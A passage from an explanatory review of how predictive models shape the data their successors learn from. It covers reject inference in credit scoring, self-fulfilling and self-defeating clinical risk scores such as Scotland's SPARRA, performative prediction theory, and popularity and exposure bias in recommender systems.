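The shadow variable has to predict the outcome well. In Bücker's simulations, ignoring the missing outcomes gave a typical error of 0.50. With 500 cases and a shadow variable that barely predicted the outcome, one standard correction did worse, with an error of 0.73. A stronger variable and more data brought the error down to 0.03.

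Neither the German data nor a second, much larger dataset contained a usable shadow variable. Bücker argues that this was bound to happen, because a bank that wants to avoid defaults will choose borrowers by the characteristics that predict default, and a characteristic used that way can't satisfy the second condition. A better candidate might be the applicant's credit record as it stood on the day of the application, if the bank bought it only afterwards.

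One honest way to fill the gap is to estimate the missing outcomes and label the estimates as conditional. *Hidden Tails* fits a repayment model on LendingClub's issued loans and extends it to all of the company's 2012 applications, including those below the minimum credit score. It presents the results as sensitivity estimates, which depend on the extension being right.

### A test on loans approved at random

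Most studies have judged reject inference on accepted loans, the same skewed sample that caused the problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias*, by Nikita Kozodoi, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues, used loans that had been approved at random. Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain and employed some of the team at the time, had approved 1,967 applications this way, including people it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of Monedo's ordinary borrowers.

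The team's own method is a cautious form of self-learning, which grew out of the framework in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). It has four steps:

1. Discard the refused applicants who look least like the accepted ones, because the model's guesses about them are unreliable. Discard those who look most like them too, because they add little.
2. Draw a random sample of the rest and score it with a simple logistic regression. Label only the applicants at the two extremes, with more bad labels than good.
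3. Train the actual scorecard, a more powerful model built from many decision trees, on the accepted loans plus these labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until performance on a mixed sample of accepted and refused applicants stops improving.

Using one type of model for the labels and another for the final scorecard reduces the risk that a model will reinforce its own mistakes. The simple model is also less prone to extreme predictions, and it can extrapolate beyond the range of the accepted borrowers, which decision trees can't do. The first step contributed the most to the gains.

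Kozodoi and colleagues began with simulated applicants, whose outcomes they knew. In each of 100 runs, a lender worked through 500 batches of applicants. It accepted the best-scoring applicants in each batch, saw who repaid, and retrained its model before the next batch. The main measure was the share of bad loans among the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants. This share was 1.4% when the lender checked its model on past accepted borrowers, but about 21% on new, unfiltered applicants. The lender's check gave such a low figure partly because the accepted borrowers had already been filtered, so the top 20% to 40% of them were a more select group than the top 20% to 40% of all applicants.

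A model that had seen everyone's outcomes, including those of refused applicants, would have cut the share of bad loans by about 6 percentage points. The lender's model improved as more loans came in but didn't catch up. The new method closed about a quarter of the gap, or 1.5 points.

In a simulated population where only 30% of people were good borrowers, the method helped when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. It helped less when good and bad applicants were hard to tell apart, because more of the estimated labels were wrong. Heckman's model did better once people overrode more than a fifth of the scorecard's decisions, but its predictions were very poor when overrides were rare.

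For the real loans, Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on Monedo's ordinary records, with 2,409 features per application, and tested them on the randomly approved group. One of their measures was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad borrower than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

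| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Leave refusals out | .7984 | 23.9% |
| Label all refusals bad | .6676 | 31.4% |
| Labels from bureau scores | .7978 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | .8033 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | .8038 | 24.0% |
| Heckman's two-step model | .8034 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | .8040 | 23.5% |
| The team's self-learning method | .8166 | 22.1% |

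Labelling all refusals bad did the most damage, although most of those labels were probably right. Monedo accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. Together with the bad rates of 39% and 66%, this implies that between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have gone bad. But the wrong labels all fell on good applicants whom the old system had misjudged, rather than at random, so they trained the new model to repeat those mistakes.

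The other established methods made little difference. Hard cutoff and parcelling raised the AUC slightly but let in slightly more bad loans. The new method's gain of .0182 means it correctly ranked nearly two more pairs in every hundred. Kozodoi and colleagues report standard errors of around .001, but they got these by repeatedly resampling the same 1,967 people. With a test group of that size, any single AUC has a standard error of about .01. Comparisons between methods are more precise because every model scored the same people, but gaps of a few ten-thousandths among the older methods are still too small to be meaningful.

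*Balancing Performance and Inclusion* describes a similar approach that combines outlier detection with labels for the cases predicted most confidently. In tests on a large real dataset, the approach had a competitive AUC and beat earlier methods on a measure designed for reject inference. The tests showed a trade-off between the two measures.

Changing how a lender tests its models mattered more than changing how it trains them. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a method called Bayesian evaluation. The lender assembles a test set of accepted and refused applicants in the same proportions as among all applicants. Accepted applicants keep their real labels. Each refused applicant gets a random label, drawn with the default probability that the old scorecard estimated. The lender redraws these labels repeatedly, calculating the model's performance each time, until the average result stabilises.

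At Monedo, AUC estimates based on accepted loans alone had a root-mean-square error (which gives extra weight to large misses) of .1234, and Bayesian evaluation reduced this to .0111. The same measure of error for the predicted share of bad loans fell from 3.6 points to 1.3. In the simulations, even badly corrupted old scores led to better estimates than leaving refused applicants out.

For refused applicants, the method evaluates the successor against labels drawn at random according to the predecessor's estimates. If the successor correctly recognises good applicants whom the predecessor rated as risky, its measured performance doesn't improve and may even fall. The method is therefore better at warning of an overoptimistic bad rate than at revealing which old refusals were mistakes.

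To estimate what this was worth, Kozodoi and colleagues modelled a lender choosing how many applicants to accept. The average loan was $375 at 17.33% interest, and the lender lost half of whatever a defaulter owed. Choosing with Bayesian evaluation added $29.27 per loan, compared with $2.97 from the improved training method. They call the larger gain a profit increase of about 8%, but it is 7.8% of the amount lent, and the interest on such a loan is only $65. The $29.27 also conflicts with their statement that the gain was at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 per loan. The evidence that better evaluation raises profit is fairly good, but the 8% figure isn't reliable.

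Fraud departments face the same gap, because a blocked payment can't lead to a fraud complaint from the cardholder. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud-blocking system at eBay on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones. A language model wrote the code that rewarded or penalised the system's decisions during training. For blocked payments, the code could use both the older scores behind the original decision and scores from the newest fraud models. The best-performing version ignored the old scores, described in a code comment as "stale-model noise", and relied on a new one.

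The researchers tested the system on the following months. When they set it to catch 80% of fraudulent spending, 55% of the money it blocked was fraudulent, compared with 47% for eBay's existing model and 50% for a system trained only on approved payments. Dropping the old scores removes one direct way for the system to inherit errors. But the newest fraud models had presumably also learned from approved payments, as nearly all such models do, so their estimates for blocked payments are still extrapolations. The test can't measure how accurate those estimates are, since blocked payments have no fraud labels.

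### Higher accuracy, fewer defaulters caught

A lender that keeps testing on its own customers can mistake a worse system for a better one. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) repeatedly retrained models using several reject inference methods. They used two machine-learning methods and the same three data sources as their earlier simulation. Accuracy rose while recall collapsed, and the models became worse at screening out defaulters.

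Scarone and Baeza-Yates had found the reverse in 2025, when accuracy slipped and recall rose. The likely explanation is which class counted as positive, and therefore whom the simulated bank admitted. In the 2026 study, recall falls as screening of defaulters gets worse, which makes sense if recall means the share of defaulters that the model identifies. In the 2025 simulation, the bank may have been admitting the people it expected to default. Recall would then rise because the bank kept adding correctly identified defaulters to its data, whereas it falls when a bank admits expected repayers, because the only defaulters added are those the model missed.

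An example with figures close to those for the Taiwanese data shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a bank starts with 10,000 randomly chosen customers, 2,200 of whom default. Its model flags 1,190 people, 770 of whom are defaulters, so its recall is 35% and its accuracy 81.5%. Then 10,000 similar people apply. The bank refuses the 1,190 whom the model flags and admits the other 8,810, of whom 1,430 default. Across all 18,810 customers, accuracy has risen to 82.6% and recall has dropped to 21%, although the model hasn't changed. Retraining can then cause real damage, because the enlarged dataset contains few new examples of the defaulters that the model was good at spotting.

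Scarone and Baeza-Yates recommend that lenders approve a small share of the applicants they would otherwise refuse, to see whether they repay. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. These approvals improved the screening of defaulters, but accuracy was highest without them, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have decided against them.

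The cost depends on the loans. In the example above, approving 5% of the 1,190 refused applicants means about 60 extra loans, and about 39 of them would default. If each good loan earns $100 and each default costs $300, the bank loses about $9,600, or 3% of the $309,000 it makes on the applicants it normally accepts. In return, it learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about 12 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a large error in its estimates but not a small one.

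## Outcomes that the earlier prediction changed

When a doctor treats a patient because a model rated her as high-risk, the records still show whether she went into hospital, whereas they can't show whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. But the patient's label reflects how she fared with the treatment. A later model trained on that label will count the effect of the treatment as part of the patient's underlying risk.

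A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning of septic shock prompts doctors to give fluids in time. It is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the outcome more likely, as when a lender charges a risky-looking borrower more than he can afford. Liley and colleagues describe the confusion that results as one between two quantities:

E[Y | X] and E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

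Here Y is 1 if the bad outcome occurs, X is the person's recorded features, and ρ₀ is the first model's score. "Do" means that someone calculated the score and gave it to people who could act on it. The first model estimates the risk with no score in use, while its successor, trained on later records, estimates the risk with the first score in use. Once everyone has a score, the records no longer show what would have happened without it.

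### Treated patients who look healthy

Suppose a hospital trains its first model on records from before it used any model, and finds that certain patients have a 40% risk of falling seriously ill within a year. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is 30% or more, and the treatment halves the risk. Each year the hospital retrains the model on the previous year's records.

| Year | Model's estimate | Doctors' decision | Share who fall ill |
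|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | treat | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | don't treat | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | treat | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | don't treat | 40% |

Each new model correctly describes the previous year but mispredicts its own. Out of 1,000 such patients, an average of 300 fall ill each year. If the hospital had kept the first model, only 200 would fall ill. That model would have looked inaccurate, because its estimate would have been twice the observed rate every year, but its estimates would have kept the patients in treatment.

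Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. A risk assessment prompts widespread vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and a later assessment suggests that nobody needs the vaccine. They also describe how the error can distort the estimated effect of a single feature. Suppose a score shows that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If the next training set pairs prescriptions recorded before the doctors stepped in with admissions recorded afterwards, it will list some people as taking the drug when they had already stopped, and the new model will underestimate the drug's risk.

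*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that adding the treatment to the model as another feature solves the problem only if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features are otherwise comparable. Doctors tend to treat people who seem sicker, so an ordinary prediction model often learns that treatment is a sign of higher risk.

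The swings can die out if doctors respond gradually. Suppose they do more for patients with higher scores, so that each point on the score takes half a point off the illness rate:

illness rate = 40 − 0.5 × score

Successive models then estimate 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and settle at about 26.7%. The carry-over factor is −0.5. Liley and colleagues prove that there is exactly one stable estimate when higher scores always lead to more treatment. Retraining approaches that estimate if the response is mild enough. If, near the stable estimate, each extra point on the score lowers the rate by a point or more, retraining eventually alternates between two values. They assume that each model fits its data perfectly, that the population stays the same and that developers discard older data.

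The stable estimate is accurate, because 26.7% of patients fall ill when doctors act on a score of 26.7%. But if doctors had kept acting on the original score of 40%, only 20% would have fallen ill. The lower score frees some of the doctors' time for other patients. Liley and colleagues therefore judge a score by how much illness it prevents on a fixed budget, and show that the stable score generally doesn't prevent the most.

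### Scotland's emergency-admission score

SPARRA, short for Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission, estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for about 80% of residents, according to Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care. Version 3 has used the same coefficients since it came into use in 2012–13.

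Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe version 4 in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. They trained it on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. For each of three dates, they used up to three years of a person's medical history to predict whether the person would have an emergency admission or die in the following year. Version 4 has an AUC of about .799, compared with .781 for version 3. If each version lists the 50,000 people with the highest predicted risk, version 4's list contains about 4,000 more people who went on to have an emergency admission or die.

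But GPs could see version 3's scores throughout those years. Suppose a risk factor gave patients a high score, and their GPs kept them out of hospital by following them up more closely. The factor would then look harmless in version 4's training data. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, GPs would see low scores for the same patients and might stop the follow-up that had kept them well.

Ideally, the team says, GPs would act on the version 3 score first, then on the risk that version 4 shows is left. Version 4 would then be used under the conditions in which it was trained. Since this is impractical, they propose giving GPs only the higher of the two scores. A patient with 40% from version 3 and 20% from version 4 would be given 40%. The team found that using the higher score made the scores slightly worse at ranking patients and less well calibrated.

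The proposal protects patients against scores that are too low but keeps scores that are too high. If better medicine has reduced the risk for some group since 2012, version 3's outdated estimate will override version 4's, and GPs will spend time on people who no longer need it. The problem will also return with version 5, because its training data will come from a period when GPs saw the combined score.

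The size of the distortion is unknown because the scores are available across Scotland and the team couldn't observe what happens without them. In the tests, version 4 was better calibrated where the two versions differed by more than 10 percentage points, but the distortion may account for part of that advantage. Successful follow-up makes version 3's high scores look like overestimates and version 4's lower scores look correct.

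The team included version 3 among the nine models that version 4 could combine, but the fitting procedure gave it zero weight. Version 3's scores could therefore affect the new scores only through the outcomes.

Villegas reported in October 2024 that Public Health Scotland would soon start promoting version 4 to health professionals (*Scottish researchers develop AI-powered tool to break ground in predictive care*). Vallejos Group, which helped develop version 4, describes it as replacing version 3 and doesn't mention the combined score.

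### Scores that cause the outcome they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction is harder to notice, because the outcomes appear to confirm it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so for the next five years these patients go without it and die. The retrained model then puts their chance of survival at 0%. ECMO may improve in the meantime, but the hospital won't find out whether it could now save such patients, because it doesn't offer them the treatment.

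In consumer credit, the extent to which a low score causes default is hard to measure because the same money troubles can cause both. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found a natural experiment in how scores treat inquiries, the checks that lenders make when someone applies for credit. More inquiries mean a lower score, but a scoring rule counts inquiries within 14 days as one. Two people with very similar credit reports can therefore have different scores because one made a second application just before the 14-day limit and the other just after it.

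An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by an average of five points. It raised defaults over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among people whose records already contained derogatory marks, such as seriously late payments, but had no effect among people with clean records. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with derogatory marks. If the share is exactly 13%, the relationship in the records would be about 15% stronger than if scores had no effect on borrowers (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15). A new scorecard trained on those records would treat the whole relationship as information about the borrowers.

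The 3.2-point effect can't be extended to larger drops in score, because at the same rate a 100-point drop would add 64 percentage points to the default rate. The experiment also covers only people who applied for credit more than once in about two weeks, and they may depend more than most on what the next lender offers.

Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* summarises a study by Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth that found a much larger effect among borrowers on an online lending marketplace. They used a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave different scores to borrowers with similar risk. A score one standard deviation higher reduced defaults over the following year by 76%. That year included the first months of the pandemic, so the effect may be smaller in normal times.

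A company that produces credit scores may not want to remove this effect. Duarte and Fonseca show that it would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults if it aimed to forecast accurately, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from non-defaulters. An invented example shows why. Half the borrowers have low scores and half have high scores, and the company knows the true default rate in each half.

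| | Scores have no effect | Low scores cause extra defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate, low scorers | 20% | 26% |
| Default rate, high scorers | 5% | 5% |
| AUC (higher is better) | .67 | .70 |
| Mean squared forecast error (lower is better) | .104 | .120 |

The six extra defaults per 100 low scorers widen the gap between the two halves, so the score appears better at telling them apart. But they also make individual outcomes harder to forecast, because a 26% risk is closer to even odds than a 20% risk. A company that chooses its models by AUC, a standard measure in the industry, therefore counts defaults that its own scores caused as evidence of a better model.

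### Where repeated retraining ends up

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. In their theory, the distribution is D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use. Retraining chooses the parameters that fit the data produced under the previous model:

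θ(t+1) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(t))

Z is a case with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, which measures the model's error. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε · β / γ < 1.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The constant β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which is high when one model is clearly best. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the size of the carry-over factor. If any of the conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge.

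The hospital with the 30% cutoff violates the condition on ε. Scores of 29.9% and 30.1% are almost identical, but only one leads to treatment, so a tiny change in the model causes a large change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem, in which the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. The retrained models alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

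*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems, and often faster. Suppose doctors respond so strongly to a risk score that the illness rate, in percent, is 40 minus the score. A hospital that trains only on the latest year gets estimates of 40%, 0%, 40% and 0%. If it weights all past years equally, its second estimate is 20%, the average of 40% and 0%. The illness rate is then also 20%, so the estimate stays there. Liley and colleagues caution that when an older model no longer fits, developers can't easily tell whether the world has changed or the model's own use has changed the outcomes.

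Even when retraining converges, another model may have a lower error once in use. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts the chance of an event as 1/2 + θx, and the real chance is

1/2 + μx + εθx.

Here μ is the feature's real effect and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Retraining gives θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t), which has the same form as the recurrence for inherited bias. With repeated retraining, θ settles at μ/(1 − ε), but the value that gives the lowest error once the model is in use is μ/(1 − 2ε).

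When μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a model with θ = 0 predicts 50% for everyone, and the event happens to 60% of people with x = +1. The stable model predicts 62.5% for this group, and 62.5% experience the event. The model with the lowest error predicts 66.7%, and 63.3% experience the event. Its prediction is slightly too high, but it pushes the outcome rate further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the miscalibration adds. If the event is a default, this "optimal" model causes more defaults among these borrowers than the stable model does. In the credit example, extra defaults increased the forecast error because the default rate rose towards 50%.

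Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence on the data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise that the two can be far apart when the influence is strong. They identify conditions under which developers can search for the model with the lowest error in use instead of retraining until the model stops changing. But both approaches aim at accurate predictions, and neither ensures that fewer patients fall ill.

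### When accuracy points the wrong way

A model can harm patients and still pass the checks that hospitals use to monitor it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

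Suppose there are equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and that when everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survived for six months. If doctors then withhold radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, its survival rate falls to 25%. The model's AUC rises from .60 to .68, so the model appears to have improved, even though 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. Retraining would then lower the survival estimate for this group to 25%, which would make withholding treatment seem even more justified.

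The reverse can happen when a model directs treatment to high-risk patients who previously got none. If the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out when a rising AUC indicates harm and when it indicates benefit, but only for a simple case in which there are two groups of patients, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

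Calibration can also be misleading. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated once doctors use it, then it has had no effect on outcomes. Either doctors treat everyone as before, or the treatments they changed make no difference. The stable model in the earlier hospital example is consistent with this result because its estimate of 26.7% is calibrated while doctors use it but was wrong for the original records, in which 40% fell ill.

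Ansari and colleagues simulated how a sound model can appear to decay. They took a published model based on electronic health records and left its predictions unchanged. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they switched the patient to "treated" with a set probability. If that patient had had the bad outcome, they removed the outcome from the data with a second probability, to represent successful treatment. The model's measured performance fell further when doctors acted more often and when treatment worked better. In further simulations, raising the treatment rate by 16 percentage points made the model's measured sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it flags) about 40% too low in relative terms, and its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that prove correct) about 65% too low.

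They propose a correction that adds the prevented outcomes back in. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat them and only 20 fall ill, so the observed positive predictive value is 20%. The corrected value is

P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A) = 0.20 − (−0.02) / 0.10 = 0.40.

D is the bad outcome, A is an alert, and CE(M) is the model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes, here 20 fewer per 1,000 patients. The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction if the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

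In the simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. In a real hospital, the correction depends on knowing how well the treatment works, which is hard to estimate from records if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that nobody wrote down. Overestimating the treatment's benefit would make a failing model look sound. Withholding the scores for some patients would avoid this problem, but those patients might lose the benefit of the model.

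Real monitoring data can be just as ambiguous. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. Each month they divided the number of readmissions by the number the model had predicted. The ratio showed no clear trend for two and a half years but may have been falling in the final year. A fall could mean that the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the model was overestimating the risk. The hospital used the model as a benchmark for its quality of care, so if care had improved, recalibrating the model to the new rate would have hidden the improvement.

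## Recommender systems trained on clicks their earlier versions arranged

When a streaming service trains a new recommender, most of its labels are clicks that people made while using the old one. The old recommender chose which films appeared on the screen and in what order, so a click depends on two things:

P(click) = P(the user notices the film) × P(the film appeals once noticed).

Only the second factor describes the user's taste. The first depends largely on whether, how often and how prominently the recommender showed the film.

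A film's place in the list strongly affects how many clicks it gets. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximate this effect with the formula n^(−0.8), where n is the position. Second place then gets 57% as much attention as first place, and tenth place gets 16%. Suppose all of 1,000 visitors notice the film in first place and it appeals to 10% of them, while the film in tenth place appeals to 30% of those who notice it. The first film gets 100 clicks and the tenth gets about 48. A successor model that ranks films by clicks will keep the less appealing film on top.

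Click data can also understate the appeal of films that the recommender seldom shows. Suppose films A and B each appeal to 25% of the people shown them, and the service shows A to 800 of its 1,000 users and B to 200. A gets 200 clicks and B gets 50. If the developers divide by the number of people shown each film, both rates are 25%. But if they count every user who didn't click as someone who didn't want the film, including those who were never shown it, the rates are 20% and 5%. These rates are each film's true appeal multiplied by the share of users shown it, so a successor trained on them ranks equally appealing films by how often its predecessor showed them.

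De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this exposure bias. Some standard training methods build it in. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), for example, trains a model to score the items a user has clicked above those he hasn't, even those he never saw. The recommender can affect the second factor too. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes people's tendency to behave like the majority, so a high play count next to a film might make it more appealing.

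Position bias is the extra attention an item gets from its place on the screen. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency, across the whole catalogue, to show popular items more often than their appeal justifies. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) distinguishes this from the natural skew in any catalogue, which exists because some films please more people than others. Narrowing occurs when an individual user's choices come to cover a smaller range.

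Popularity bias and narrowing don't always go together. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues imagine four users who each choose a different item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender leads all four to choose both A and B. Each user now chooses two items instead of one, but nobody chooses C or D.

### Two equally good films over three generations

Suppose films A and B each appeal to 20% of the people who notice them. A service shows the two films a total of 10,000 times in each generation. In the first generation it slightly favors A, which gets 5,500 showings and 1,100 clicks, while B gets 4,500 showings and 900 clicks. The split in later generations depends on how each new recommender turns clicks into showings.

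| Rule for the next generation | A's share of exposure, generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare clicks per showing | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Share exposure in proportion to clicks | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Put the film with more clicks first, the other second | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Share exposure in proportion to the square of clicks | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| Show only the film with more clicks | 55% | 100% | 100% |

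Sharing exposure in proportion to clicks preserves the head start indefinitely, even though it looks fair. Under the square rule, A gets 1,381 clicks in the third generation and B gets 619, although people like the two films equally.

The second and fourth rows are cases of one formula. If A has a share s of the clicks and the recommender shares out exposure by the kth power of clicks, A's next share is

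s^k / (s^k + (1 − s)^k).

Near an even split, the carry-over factor is k. With k = 1, A's advantage of 5 percentage points persists. With k = 2, it nearly doubles each time, to 9.9 points and then 19.1. These figures are averages. With real clicks, chance would also move the split, as in the urn model of police patrols.

Even a recommender that measured appeal perfectly would magnify small differences. If A appealed to 20% of people and B to 19%, it would rank A first. By the attention formula above, A would get 200 clicks per 1,000 visitors and B 109. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that better prediction alone doesn't solve this, because ranking itself concentrates attention at the top of the list.

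### Simulations of repeated retraining

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users over 100 rounds, adding ten new items each round. Every round, each user picked one item they hadn't tried, based on their own expectations and the item's place in their recommendation list. The researchers tested four common types of recommender, along with a random one and an ideal one based on users' true preferences. In some runs they trained the recommender once, halfway through, and in others they retrained it every round after the first ten.

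The study measured how alike users had become by pairing each user with the one the recommender scored as most similar, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. After a single training, the pairs became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then drifted back. With constant retraining, all four types of recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. This difference kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. The users who lost the most enjoyment relative to the ideal tended to be those who had become most like their partners.

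On average, the simulated users could already predict about 98% of how much they would enjoy an item. Recommendations could therefore add little to what they knew, which may be one reason satisfaction didn't rise.

*T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for such simulations, repeated the experiment with 400 trials per recommender and found a similar pattern. The replication isn't fully independent, because the original paper left some details open, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance, and the team ruled out many versions and chose the one closest to the original results. In a further experiment, creators adapted by making more of whatever users had just chosen. On average, each creator's output narrowed under every recommender, even the random one, so this effect doesn't require a biased ranking.

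Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of the MovieLens website. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, each time adding films from users' recommendation lists to their profiles and retraining. One recommender used Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), one looked for users with similar ratings, and one suggested the most popular films a user hadn't yet rated. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three, most steeply with BPR. The share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user fell.

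They also derive the size of the effect. If the data hold D ratings, users add K new ones, and recommended films are more popular than the average in the data by an amount θ, the average rises by

Kθ / (D + K).

With a million old ratings, 10,000 new ones and θ = 500, it rises by about 5. The derivation assumes that θ stays positive, so it describes how popularity bias accumulates but doesn't show that a given recommender has that bias.

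Men had supplied 75% of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres in women's profiles moved towards that of the whole population, and women's profiles drifted further from their starting point than men's. Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the recorded tastes changed, not anyone's real preferences. A successor would then learn from less accurate records of women's tastes. Women's profiles may have drifted further partly because they were shorter. Women had rated an average of 144 films and men 174, so each added film changed a woman's profile more.

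Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study an individual loop, in which seeing an item changes how much the user likes it. A loop is degenerate if the user's interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In the simplest version, interest μ in an item that the recommender keeps showing follows

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b.

This equation has the same form as the recurrence for inherited bias, with 1 + k as the carry-over factor. Interest settles if k is between −2 and 0 and diverges if k is positive. In a version with random variation, interest degenerates if it tends to keep rising once it is high and to keep falling once it is low.

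Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user choosing from 100 items, five at a time, for 5,000 steps. Greater accuracy sped up the loop. Recommenders that used the user's true interests degenerated fastest, those that had to learn from clicks were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. Adding new items helped, but how much depended on the method. A recommender that always tried unseen items first almost stopped degenerating when the pool grew with the square root of time, while another needed steady growth to do the same. The recommenders that used the user's true interests degenerated at every growth rate tested.

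### Variety for one person and across a catalogue

Simulation results also differ on who loses variety. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase histories and found that the loop made individuals' purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer products, as in the example of the four users.

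The same team extended the work to music in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They simulated 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners, and retrained each of eight recommenders monthly for two years. They varied the adoption rate (the share of choices that users take from the recommendations) from 0 to 100%.

On Amazon, more adoption generally meant more concentrated demand, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when one product gets all the sales. For one recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, it changed little. At the end of the two years, individual Last.fm listeners who followed recommendations more often had spread their plays more evenly, and the same effect was present but weaker for some Amazon shoppers.

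But when the researchers followed users through the two years, individual variety fell steadily at every adoption rate. They conclude that the loop gradually narrows people's choices. However, variety fell even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody takes a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the whole explanation. The simulated users' own habits may explain much of the fall. When they chose for themselves, 40% of their options were overall bestsellers and another 40% were things they had often chosen before.

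The measure of individual variety is also questionable. It depends only on how evenly a person's purchases are spread over the products they have bought, so someone who buys only coffee gets a perfect score.

### Experiments on live platforms

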